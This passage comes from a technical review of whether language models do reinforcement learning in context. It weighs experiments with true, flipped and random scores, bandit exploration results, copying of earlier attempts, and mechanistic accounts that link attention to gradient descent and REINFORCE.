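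On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 7.9% to 18.8%, or from about two of the 30 problems to between five and six. On AMC, an easier competition, it rose from 34.8% to 55.3%.

The voted answer was correct for only 16.6% of the AIME questions, yet 71.7% of the verdicts were right. Jiang and colleagues call this a "lucky reward". Suppose the correct answer is 70, and the model answers 12, 12, 45, 70, 8, 33, 90 and 101. The vote picks 12, but five of the eight verdicts are still right, because 45, 8, 33, 90 and 101 are marked wrong and are wrong.

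The vote's 71.7% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that called every answer wrong would have done better. The model at first answered only 7.9% of the real questions correctly, so that judge would have been right about 92% of the time. In the example, it would be right seven times out of eight. The vote's worst mistake in the example was marking the one correct answer wrong. Most of the accurate verdicts are negative, and Monea's results suggest that models make poor use of negative verdicts.

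TR-ICRL also uses written comments and a final vote, either of which could help without the scores. With a fixed token budget, it scored 71.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while Best-of-N with 16 samples scored 69.6%. On AMC, Reflexion scored 55.4% and TR-ICRL scored 53.0%.

Performance declined in the later rounds, which the team attributes to the context becoming longer and more contradictory. After the sixth and tenth rounds, Qwen3-8B did worse on AMC than it had without the method.

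### Exploration without being told how

Bandit tasks test exploration more directly. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave such tasks to language models in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). According to Monea and colleagues, most of the results were negative, and the one prompting strategy that worked could not extend beyond very simple problems.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the reasons. They told Gemma2, an open model from Google, that it was a bandit algorithm in a room of coloured buttons, with the goal of maximising the total reward. The prompt listed its recent presses and their rewards. Given ten buttons, 50 presses and step-by-step reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, while the 9-billion and 27-billion versions tried 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried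 about 25%. After about ten presses, the models mostly stopped trying new buttons and kept to the best one so far.

Settling too early on the best button so far is poor exploration, but it is still a response to reward. The models earned clearly more than random choice would have, but less than UCB. This could be a weak form of reinforcement learning by the narrow definition.

The smallest model was also biased toward repeating the choices in its history. When the researchers filled that history with presses of one button, the model chose that button 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and usually preferred the button with the highest reward. In this experiment, the imitation account fits the small model well and the large one badly, so model size can affect which account seems right.

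The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the greedy action, so a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. RL training on their own reasoning made the models explore more and follow that reasoning more often, but their exploration was still not optimal.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated choosing what to try from interpreting the results. Their task has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the unusual button. The presses earn no reward, so this isn't a standard bandit task, but it tests a skill that a reward learner needs.

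The best possible player is right 67.8% of the time. People averaged about 61%, and so did the best language model. Across eight models tested at low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from choosing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Several models that reasoned at length interpreted the evidence as well as people did. Every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one model.

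Greediness can't explain this result, because a greedy player would do well in this task. The best strategy is to keep pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be the unusual one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 instead chose buttons almost independently of what it had seen.

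## Is it the score that causes the improvement?

The score often contributes little to the improvement. Kwon and colleagues gave a small model false, random or no scores for its earlier attempts, and it improved about as much as with true scores. Their evidence comes mostly from programming exercises, where an earlier attempt can be useful even without a score. Song and colleagues, who mainly used larger models and other tasks, found that performance fell without the scores.

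### Wrong labels in ordinary examples

Researchers had already asked a similar question about the labels in worked examples. Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to classify. If the model learns the task from these pairs, random labels should make it perform much worse. Sewon Min's group tested this on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) and found that random labels barely lowered performance. The examples helped mainly by showing what sort of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to lay out an answer. Even when the model didn't know the possible labels, using random English words as labels worked significantly better than leaving labels out.

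A model that can already tell a good review from a bad one needs the examples only to identify the task. As a counterargument, Kwon and colleagues cite *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. Wei's group found that large models tend to follow flipped labels, calling good reviews "negative" if the examples do, while small models mostly keep to what they learned in training.

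Both papers used models that are now several generations old. Monea and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B could learn meaningless label names from its context, so even a fairly small model can use labels when it has no other way to do the task. Scores may work the same way, mattering most when the attempts themselves don't show which were good.

### Changing the scores and keeping the attempts

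Kwon and colleagues studied the simplest form of ICRL, where the prompt contains the model's raw attempts and their scores, with no summaries or reflections. Their main model was Qwen-3.5-9B. They used 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each program's score was the share of unit tests it passed.

The model began each task with an empty memory. After every round, the researchers added its latest attempt to the memory, with a score that depended on the condition:

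- True scores.
- Flipped scores, so that a program that passed 80% of the tests had a score of 20%.
- Random scores, drawn from the scores that really occurred.
- No scores.

The coding tasks ran for 50 rounds, and the prompt showed at most ten attempts, chosen at random from the memory. ScienceWorld ran for ten rounds with every attempt in the prompt. As a baseline, the model also made attempts with no memory.

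With true scores, the model clearly beat the baseline on all three benchmarks. Random scores and no scores gave about the same results. With flipped scores, the model did slightly worse than with true scores on the two coding benchmarks, but its results were still closer to those with true scores than to the baseline. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

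The table shows the average advantage of true scores in the final results for each task, with 95% confidence intervals. The unit is percentage points of tests passed for the coding tasks and game points for ScienceWorld.

| Benchmark | Advantage over random scores | Advantage over no scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | 3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | 2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | 1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
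| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | 2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. On HumanEval+, true scores could improve results by as much as 13 percentage points over no scores. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the effect is zero, but argue that even the top of each interval is a small fraction of the total improvement over the baseline. However, 13 points would be a small fraction only if the total improvement were several times as large. The statistical comparison also leaves out flipped scores, which are the stronger test of whether the model learns from reward.

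The prompt for the coding tasks described the numbers as success rates on unit tests and included an instruction to write a program, but no instruction to get a higher score. A model could therefore follow the instructions without acting on the numbers, so the coding results count against the RL account but not against the instruction-following one.

In ScienceWorld, the prompt did tell the model to imitate high-scoring behaviour and avoid repeating low-scoring behaviour. Flipping the scores still made no clear difference, which is a problem for both accounts. But when the researchers replaced the numbers with the words "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", Qwen did worse with flipped scores than with true ones. It could apparently act on evaluations in this game if they were in words.

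### The same attempts for every condition

When the memory grows from round to round, a change in the scores can change the model's next attempt, which then enters the memory. After a while, the conditions differ in their attempts as well as their scores. To prevent this, Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment with a fixed memory of five attempts per task, identical in every condition except for the scores. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each coding benchmark, which makes 360 pairs of a task and a model, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

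| Group | Result with true scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | No better than without a memory | 213 (59.2%) |
| Reward-agnostic | Better than without a memory, but random or flipped scores did at least as well | 133 (36.9%) |
| Reward-sensitive | Better than without a memory and better than both random and flipped scores | 14 (3.9%) |

Only 14 of the 147 pairs that improved, just under 10%, were reward-sensitive. That share is too low to be explained only by the scores not mattering. If the true, random and flipped scores worked equally well and never tied, the true scores would come first at least a third of the time by luck.

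The most likely explanation is that many of the results were ties, which the researchers counted as reward-agnostic. Suppose a model fails some tests without a memory and passes all of them with any of the three kinds of scores. That pair counts as reward-agnostic, even though true scores could not have done better than the others. The 14 pairs therefore show that true scores rarely did strictly better, which is a weaker result than showing that they have no effect.

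When the memory was allowed to grow, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive, the highest share on any of the three benchmarks and far above the 10% found in the fixed-memory experiment. Chance could still explain a share that high, because selecting the tasks on which true scores beat the baseline also selects tasks on which they did so by luck. This selection can raise the share expected by chance from a third to as much as a half.

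### What the model copies

The two accounts also disagree about which attempts the model will repeat. An RL learner should repeat its high-scoring attempts and avoid its low-scoring ones, while an imitator should repeat whatever it sees. Kwon and colleagues measured this for the best and the worst of ten attempts at each coding task. For an attempt $\tau$, a task $q$ and a memory $M$, they calculated

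$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

and averaged it over the tokens of the attempt. This is how much more probable the attempt becomes when it is in the prompt than when the prompt contains only the other nine. They also had Qwen-3.5-9B write new programs and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt, ignoring superficial differences.

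| What the prompt contained | Worst attempt: $\Delta$ | Worst attempt: copied | Best attempt: $\Delta$ | Best attempt: copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | – | 0.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| The same, but with this attempt's score flipped | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

Without any scores, putting the worst attempt in the prompt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average ($e^{0.416} \approx 1.5$). The effect was smaller for the best attempt, perhaps because the model was already more likely to write it. Including an attempt in the prompt therefore makes the model more likely to repeat it, even if the attempt was bad.

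Adding true scores made the worst attempt less probable and the best attempt more probable, and flipping an attempt's score did the opposite. An RL learner would make the same changes. Kwon and colleagues emphasise that the changes are small. The largest in the table, relative to showing no scores, is 0.058, or 14% of the 0.416 change that came from seeing the attempt.

The 14% depends on the choice of comparison. A true low score lowered the figure for the worst attempt by 0.056, and a false high score raised it by 0.058. Calling the same attempt good instead of bad therefore raised the figure by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of seeing the attempt. Compared with true scores, flipping every score in the memory raised the figure by 0.134, to 0.494. This increase is almost a third of the effect of seeing the attempt.

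Seeing the best attempt raised the rate of copying it from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding the true score raised the rate to 3.0%, so the score had the larger effect. However, the paper gives no margins of error for these rates, and its appendix lists the rate for the best attempt with a flipped score as 2.4% instead of 1.6%. Differences of about one percentage point are therefore hard to rely on.

Copying was also hard to suppress. Qwen wrote a program that matched one of the ten attempts 16.3% of the time when its prompt contained only the task, and 30.5% of the time when the prompt also included the attempts and their true scores. Giving every attempt a score of zero lowered this to about 27%. Telling the model not to imitate the repeated failures and to try something meaningfully different left it at about 30%. In this experiment, imitation therefore describes the model better than either of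 the other accounts.

### Position, repetition and reasoning

Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which Qwen copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Adding five extra copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Kwon and colleagues point out that these effects are much larger than any effect of the score, and that the arrangement of worked examples matters similarly in ordinary ICL.

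But the same changes barely affected how often the model copied the worst attempt. It did so 3.2% of the time when that attempt came last and 3.5% of the time with five extra copies, compared with 2.5% otherwise. (One passage in the appendix reports the large effects for the worst attempt, but the main text and the tables report them for the best.) A model that copied whatever it had seen last or most often would have copied bad attempts as readily as good ones. Qwen seems to have distinguished good programs from bad ones, either from their scores or by reading the code. Repeating the test with flipped scores would show which of the two it relied on.

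Qwen was also more selective when it reasoned, writing a short thought about the earlier attempts before its program. It copied the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. The RL account predicts this behaviour, but one would also expect it from a model that thinks about which program to reuse. The researchers didn't combine reasoning with flipped scores, so Qwen may have judged the attempts by their code rather than their scores. In the fixed-memory experiment, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reasoned before answering but had no more reward-sensitive tasks than the other models.

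### What makes an earlier attempt useful

If the scores explain little of the improvement, the attempts must explain most of it. To find out what makes them useful, Kwon and colleagues filled Qwen's memory with different kinds of material and compared its average results:

| Material in the memory | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from the memory at the end of an ICRL run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
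| Those attempts with their middle parts reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Those attempts spliced together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Those attempts with a syntax error added | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code or random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

The ScienceWorld results are negative because a disastrous action in the game can cost 100 points.

An RL learner's later attempts should be more useful to it than independent attempts, because they come from an improved policy. Attempts from the end of a run were no better on MBPP+ and seemed worse on ScienceWorld, which is further evidence against the RL account for this model. The damaged attempts worked about as well as the intact ones. The researchers conclude that the model relies on the attempts' form and relevance to the task, not on whether their content makes sense.

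This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because damaged code can still contain a useful idea. In the paper's example, the researchers spliced together two programs that calculate Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. The result doesn't run, but it contains most of the standard method, in which each row of a triangle of numbers begins with the last number of the row above. A human programmer could learn the method from it, and a language model might too.

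The comparison also doesn't show how much the intact attempts were helping, because it has no result for an empty memory. In the earlier test with a fixed memory, attempts with true scores had not improved Qwen's results on 22 of the 30 MBPP+ tasks. If intact attempts help little, damaging them can't make much difference. But the low results for random code and for attempts at a different task could mean that irrelevant material is harmful.

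The evidence that attempts must be relevant comes mainly from MBPP+. On ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as attempts from the end of a run on the same task. The researchers attribute the smaller drop there to the many actions that ScienceWorld tasks share.

Another result suggests that the quality of the attempts does matter. In both coding benchmarks, a memory of the highest-scoring attempts gave better results than a memory of the lowest-scoring ones. The experimenters' code used the scores to choose the attempts, so the model could benefit from the scores without reading them.

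### Song's tests without scores

Song and colleagues also changed parts of their method to see what it depended on. They ran these tests on the Game of 24, the writing task and ScienceWorld. In addition to the versions that only asked for different answers or only asked for higher rewards, they tried three others:

- Every score in the prompt was zero.
- The prompt contained only the three latest attempts.
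- The prompt had no instruction about how to use the attempts.

The results appear only as curves, without stated numbers. Performance fell when the prompt contained fewer attempts or lacked the real scores. The two full versions of the method and the version that always asked for higher rewards performed best.

The test with zeros suggests that the model uses the scores, but a zero isn't the same as no score. If "Reward: 0" appears beside a good step, the model may treat that step as a mistake and abandon it. It would then do worse because the scores were misleading, even if removing them would have done no harm. The version with only an instruction to give different answers left the scores out, but that instruction was also new, so the missing scores may not explain the poor results.

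The effect of a shorter context doesn't help decide between the accounts, because an RL learner would lose some of its experience and an imitator would have fewer attempts to draw on. The version without an instruction is more informative. It still showed the model all its scores, so a model that did RL on its own should have performed just as well, yet this version was not among the best. That suggests the instruction contributes to the improvement, as the instruction-following account predicts.

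None of these tests used random or flipped scores. Such controls would be most useful in the experiment where GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of unfamiliar papers. If the model recovered just as much of the wording with random scores, it could not have been learning from the true ones. If random scores reduced its performance to that of the other methods, the true scores would be the only plausible explanation for its lead.

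### Why the results disagree

Kwon and colleagues call this kind of ICRL a special case of ICL, and Song and colleagues accept that it is one if ICL includes every kind of learning from the context. The two groups disagree about whether the scores cause much of the improvement, and differences between their experiments could explain this.

Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Kwon and colleagues got most of their evidence from a 9-billion-parameter model, and they say that models with more than 100 billion parameters remain untested. OpenAI and Google haven't published the sizes of the other models in the fixed-memory experiment. Size could matter a great deal. In the button experiment, the smallest Gemma2 model mostly copied its history, while the largest mostly followed the rewards.

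A model can find the mistake in a program by reading the code, but it can learn how good a button is only from the reward for pressing it. In *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, Xia, Liu and colleagues tested models on dueling bandits, where the player chooses two options at a time and learns only which of them won. The strongest models did well at first without special training, as measured by how far the better of their two choices fell short of the best option available. They had to use the feedback to do this, because they had no other information about the options.

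The prompts of Song and colleagues gave more detailed scores than those of Kwon and colleagues. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues' prompts gave a reward after each action. One attempt earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water and almost nothing for the actions that followed, so the model could see which actions to repeat. Kwon and colleagues' prompts described the score as the total for the whole attempt, which doesn't show which actions earned the points.

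Song and colleagues told the model to aim for higher rewards in at least half of the rounds. Kwon and colleagues made no such request in their coding prompts. This difference can't explain the disagreement about ScienceWorld, where both groups asked for higher-scoring behaviour.

Kwon and colleagues plotted the average result in each round, while Song and colleagues evaluated the altered versions of their method mainly by the best result so far, which rewards variety. Suppose two methods each make 50 attempts at every puzzle, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the first method's attempts are independent, it solves 99.5% of the puzzles at least once, since $1 - 0.9^{50} = 0.995$. If the second method repeats its first answer every time, it solves only 10% of them.

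These two methods have the same average result in each round. So if low scores only discourage a model from repeating itself, they could greatly improve the best result so far without visibly changing the average. Song and colleagues also plotted the altered versions' ordinary results for each round in their appendix, but comparing the two measures would require the underlying numbers.

The experiment by Monea and colleagues, in which flipping the rewards removed almost all the gain, differs from the coding experiments in similar ways. Its feedback was a sentence, which may be easier for a model to use than a number. It is also harder to judge whether a label fits a customer's message by reading the two together than to judge whether a program is correct by reading it. In their best methods, code removes the attempts marked as wrong, so flipping the verdicts also changes which attempts the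 model sees. The prompt then fills with wrong answers, and a model that only imitated them would fail too.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that ICRL succeeds mainly where the model could already produce the high-scoring attempts, and that scores alone can't easily override its tendency to imitate some attempts over others. This limit would fit most of these results. They didn't determine whether the model can't interpret the scores or can interpret them but doesn't use them. The small but consistent changes in what Qwen copied suggest that it can interpret them to some extent.

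### Asking for low scores

Telling a model that low scores are good would separate reward-seeking from instruction-following better than flipping the scores does, but neither Kwon and colleagues nor Song and colleagues did this.

A bandit task would suit such a test, because the model can find the worst button only from the rewards it has seen. A capable model asked for a low-scoring program, by contrast, could write a bad one without looking at any scores. The prompt could ask for the smallest total and call the numbers "points", because the word "reward" could suggest that more is better. If the model learned to press the worst button as quickly as it learns to press the best one under the usual instruction, its choices would depend on the request, and it would be using the numbers only as information for carrying out that request.

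The model would also have to respond to instructions about its earlier attempts. Qwen-3.5-9B copied those attempts at almost the same rate when the prompt told it to do something different, so if it failed to seek low scores, that would prove little about whether it seeks reward.

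## Does the model compute anything like a reinforcement learning update?

Language models compute some of the quantities that an RL update needs. Researchers have found parts of the network that track the scores in a prompt, and a signal in one model that resembles the error term of a standard RL algorithm. They have not shown that these parts work together as an RL algorithm, and most of them would also be useful to a model that was only following an instruction to get a higher score.

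### Attention as a weighted sum

A transformer keeps a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and each layer revises it. An attention layer does this by adding in information from the context. It gives each token $i$ a key $k_i$, which helps determine how much the token counts, and a value $v_i$, which is the information it contributes. It also calculates a query $q$ from the current token, whose state $h$ then becomes

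$$h + P\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

This leaves out a constant that scales the dot products. Training sets the matrix $P$ and the matrices that produce the keys, queries and values. The formula for the weights $w_i$ is called softmax, and it makes them all positive and add up to 1. A layer usually has many attention heads, each with its own matrices.

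Theorists often study linear attention, which uses the dot product $q \cdot k_i$ itself as the weight. Suppose the dot products for two tokens are 2 and −1. Linear attention adds twice the first token's value and subtracts the second's. Softmax attention gives the tokens weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so it still adds a little of the second token's value.

### Gradient descent on the examples

A weighted sum can do the work of a learning algorithm, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their prompts contain $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input $x$. An ordinary program could fit a linear model $y = Wx$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes $W$ in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Starting from $W = 0$, one step with step size $\eta$ gives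 the prediction

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This has the same form as linear attention. The keys are the earlier inputs, the query is the new input, the values are the answers, and $P$ supplies the factor $\eta/N$. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the new input is 3, the weights are 3 and 6, and the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With a step size of 0.4, $\eta/N$ is 0.2, so the prediction is 6, which is correct.

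The researchers then trained small transformers on problems like this, with ten examples each. A single layer of linear attention learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, though they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

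Even if they are right about language models, this is not RL. The formula needs the correct answers $y_i$, so the feedback is instructive.

### Possible weights and real ones

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that a real model has them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make this objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They point out that researchers trained the small transformers on the same kind of problem they tested them on, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text.

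They also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, but LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because many sets of matrices do the same calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match. A model that mixed its inputs and answers across the same coordinates could run the same algorithm with hardly any zeros.

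The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied noticeably, and more than they did after training with two versions of gradient descent that can depend on order.

The team also compared the model's ten most probable next tokens when it was prompted with a few examples and when it was fine-tuned on the same examples. Prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy and fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%, which the team describes as comparable to prompting with a few examples. Prompting seems to draw on something the model had already learned about the task.

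These experiments rule out a simple equivalence between prompting and fine-tuning, but not gradient descent on some smaller model inside the network, since Shen and colleagues tried only a few guesses about where that model might be. They therefore call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Theoretical work on the idea has continued, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the plain dot product between inputs with another measure of similarity.

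### Recognising the task

A different account treats ICL as working out which task the prompt comes from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set it out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents have topics and styles that persist from one sentence to the next, so a model that predicts text well has to infer these hidden properties, which the paper calls latent concepts. The examples in a prompt share a concept too, namely the task. The model's prediction is then an average over possible tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

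$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to the task "label the sentiment" and 90% to "label the topic", and each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under the sentiment task. One example raises the probability of the sentiment task to 53%, and a second raises it to 92%. The model's answers improve quickly, though it has learned nothing new about sentiment.

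The team tested the idea by training transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, on a small artificial dataset. Both learned in context. Standard LSTMs have no attention layers, so this kind of learning doesn't depend on attention acting as gradient descent. The experiments also reproduced the sensitivity to order that is hard to explain with the gradient-descent account.

The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes several later versions of the Bayesian account with weaker assumptions. One of them limits the prediction error to $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components that the data could come from and $\tau$ is the length of the context. Doubling the context length halves this limit, while squaring $N$ only doubles it.

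Task recognition explains why random labels did so little harm in Min's experiments, but it explains Monea's results with numbered labels less well, because the model could not have known those labels' meanings in advance. Real models also fail some tests of Bayesian consistency, including the martingale tests by Falck and colleagues. The account is best taken as a rough description of the model's predictions. It doesn't specify the calculation that produces them, so it could be compatible with gradient descent or an RL update inside the network.

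### Weighting past outputs by their scores

Kaneko and Baldwin adapted von Oswald's approach to prompts that contain scores instead of correct answers. They start from REINFORCE, which multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by its reward $r_i$ minus a baseline $b$, averages over the $N$ outputs, and changes the weights by $\eta$ times the result. A prompt can't change the weights, so they consider applying the same rule to the hidden state $h$ instead. In their simplified model, each output is a single vector $y$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(h^\top W y)$, where the matrix $W$ is the output map. The gradient for output $i$ is then $W(y_i - \bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average output under the current probabilities.

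Now let $b$ be the average score $\bar{r}$. The centred scores $r_i - \bar{r}$ add up to zero, so the terms with $\bar{y}$ cancel out and leave

$$\Delta h = \frac{\eta}{N}\,W\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\,y_i$$

An attention layer can produce almost the same sum if its matrices use the score as the key, 1 as the query and the output vector as the value. The layer then weights each past output by its score and adds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i y_i$ to the state.

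The two updates are equal under three conditions:

- The attention is linear.
- The scores in the context are already centred.
- The output map $W$ is the identity matrix, which means that it leaves every vector as it is.

Ordinary prompts and models don't meet these conditions. The prompts in this study contain raw scores such as 61 and 78, which would make the layer move the state towards both outputs. An earlier layer could subtract the average score first, but the proof doesn't show that any real model does this. Kaneko and Baldwin therefore call the general relationship a structural analogy.

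A plain instruction contains no scored outputs, so it gives this mechanism nothing to add up.

### An example with two outputs

Suppose a model can give only two outputs, represented by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its state is (0, 0), so each has a probability of 50%. The prompt shows both, with centred scores of +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, and the step size is 1. The state moves by

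$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.5\,(1, 0) - 0.5\,(0, 1)\big] = (0.25,\, -0.25)$$

The first output's probability is now $e^{0.25}/(e^{0.25} + e^{-0.25})$, or about 62%. REINFORCE gives the same result. The average output is (0.5, 0.5), so the two gradients are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying each gradient by its centred score and averaging gives (0.25, −0.25) again.

Kaneko and Baldwin also prove a limit on how far one such update can move the output probabilities. In this example, the KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.030, and the limit is 0.0625. They compare this limit to the KL penalty in RL training. However, the limit depends only on the size of the step, so a small change unrelated to the scores would have a similar limit.

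### Why softmax attention doesn't push away bad outputs

With softmax attention, the weights in the construction are proportional to $\exp(r_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how much more weight high scores get than low ones. These weights are never negative, so a bad output moves the state toward itself less than a good one does, but doesn't move it away. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence.

The difference appears only when there is a third output that the prompt doesn't show. Suppose all three start with equal probability, and $\tau = 1$:

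| Output | Before | After linear attention | After softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in the prompt | 33% | 42% | 47% |
| Bad, in the prompt | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Not in the prompt | 33% | 33% | 23% |

Linear attention makes the bad output less likely than the untried one, as an RL learner should, but softmax attention makes it more likely. With 98 untried outputs and every output starting at 1%, the bad one would rise to 1.3% with softmax attention and fall to 0.8% with linear attention. A language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, so this may partly explain why Kwon and colleagues found that even the worst attempt became more probable when it was in the prompt.

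Other parts of the network could do the subtraction. For example, a second head could weight both outputs equally and subtract their average. Together, the two heads would move the state 0.23 towards the good output and 0.23 away from the bad one, which is close to what linear attention does.

### Scores and probabilities in real models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the theory on five open models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families. Two of the tasks used prompt optimisation, in which the model rewrites a prompt to get better results. One used the reading benchmark DROP and the other used the school-maths benchmark GSM8K. The model first produced eight outputs. The researchers then added these to the context with their scores, ordered from lowest to highest, followed by an instruction to generate a higher-scoring output. They measured how much the log-probability of each of the eight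 outputs changed compared with a prompt without the scored outputs.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the output with the highest score gains the most, the next highest gains the second most, and so on:

| Model | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.71 | 0.74 |

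Shuffling the scores among the outputs reduced the correlations to between −0.03 and 0.03. The paper presents this as causal evidence that the model responds to the scores. That conclusion depends on which scores were used to calculate the new correlations, which the paper doesn't specify. If they were the original scores, the result shows that good outputs gain more only when the prompt labels them as good. If they were the shuffled scores, it shows that the model did not respond to the scores in the prompt. The original correlations would then need another explanation, such as the best output always coming last.

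A further test on DROP supports the first reading. The correlation averaged 0.06 without scores in the prompt, compared with 0.63 when the scores were decimals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's results improved over ten rounds by only 0.02 without scores and by 0.19 with them. Kwon and colleagues found no clear benefit from scores in their programming tasks, possibly because those prompts, unlike the DROP ones, didn't ask for a higher score.

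A rank correlation can be strong even when the scores have little effect, because ranks ignore the size of the differences. If four outputs have scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and their log-probabilities rise by 0.400, 0.401, 0.402 and 0.403, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, yet nearly all of the increase comes from something other than the score. The high correlations are therefore compatible with Kwon and colleagues' finding that the score had much less effect than seeing the attempt did.

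### Comparison with a real REINFORCE step

The most direct test compared prompting with training. Kaneko and Baldwin used the same eight outputs and scores to update the model's weights with one step of REINFORCE, then measured how the log-probability of each output changed. They compared these eight changes with the eight caused by the prompt, treating each set as a vector. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was above 0.45 for every combination of model and task, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

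A cosine of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, so the changes from prompting and training are partly aligned but far from equivalent. Like rank correlation, cosine similarity ignores the size of the changes. Putting outputs in a prompt also tends to make all of them more likely, and REINFORCE would do the same if the scores were all positive and the researchers subtracted no baseline. The cosine would then be positive even if the scores had no effect on the changes from prompting. The researchers' formula for REINFORCE includes a baseline, which would largely remove this problem, but they don't state whether the training step used it.

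They also found that when the number of outputs in the prompt, $N$, grew from 2 to 32, the average size of the changes shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, as the factor $\eta/N$ in the theory predicts. A pure imitator would probably show the same pattern, because it would spread its attention over more examples.

### Attention heads that follow the score

The construction requires attention heads that give more weight to outputs with higher scores. Kaneko and Baldwin found a small number of such heads in every model, mostly in the middle and later layers. When they multiplied the output of these heads by 1.5, the correlation between scores and probability changes rose by 15% to 23%. Halving the heads' output lowered it by 31% to 42%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed it by less than 5%. The heads that favor higher-scoring outputs therefore help cause the model's response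 to scores.

This is good evidence that the model uses the scores, but it doesn't show whether the model is doing RL or following instructions. Every prompt asked for a higher-scoring output, so a model following that instruction would also have to identify which earlier outputs scored well. Repeating the experiment with a request for a lower score would show whether the heads still favour high scores or switch to low ones.

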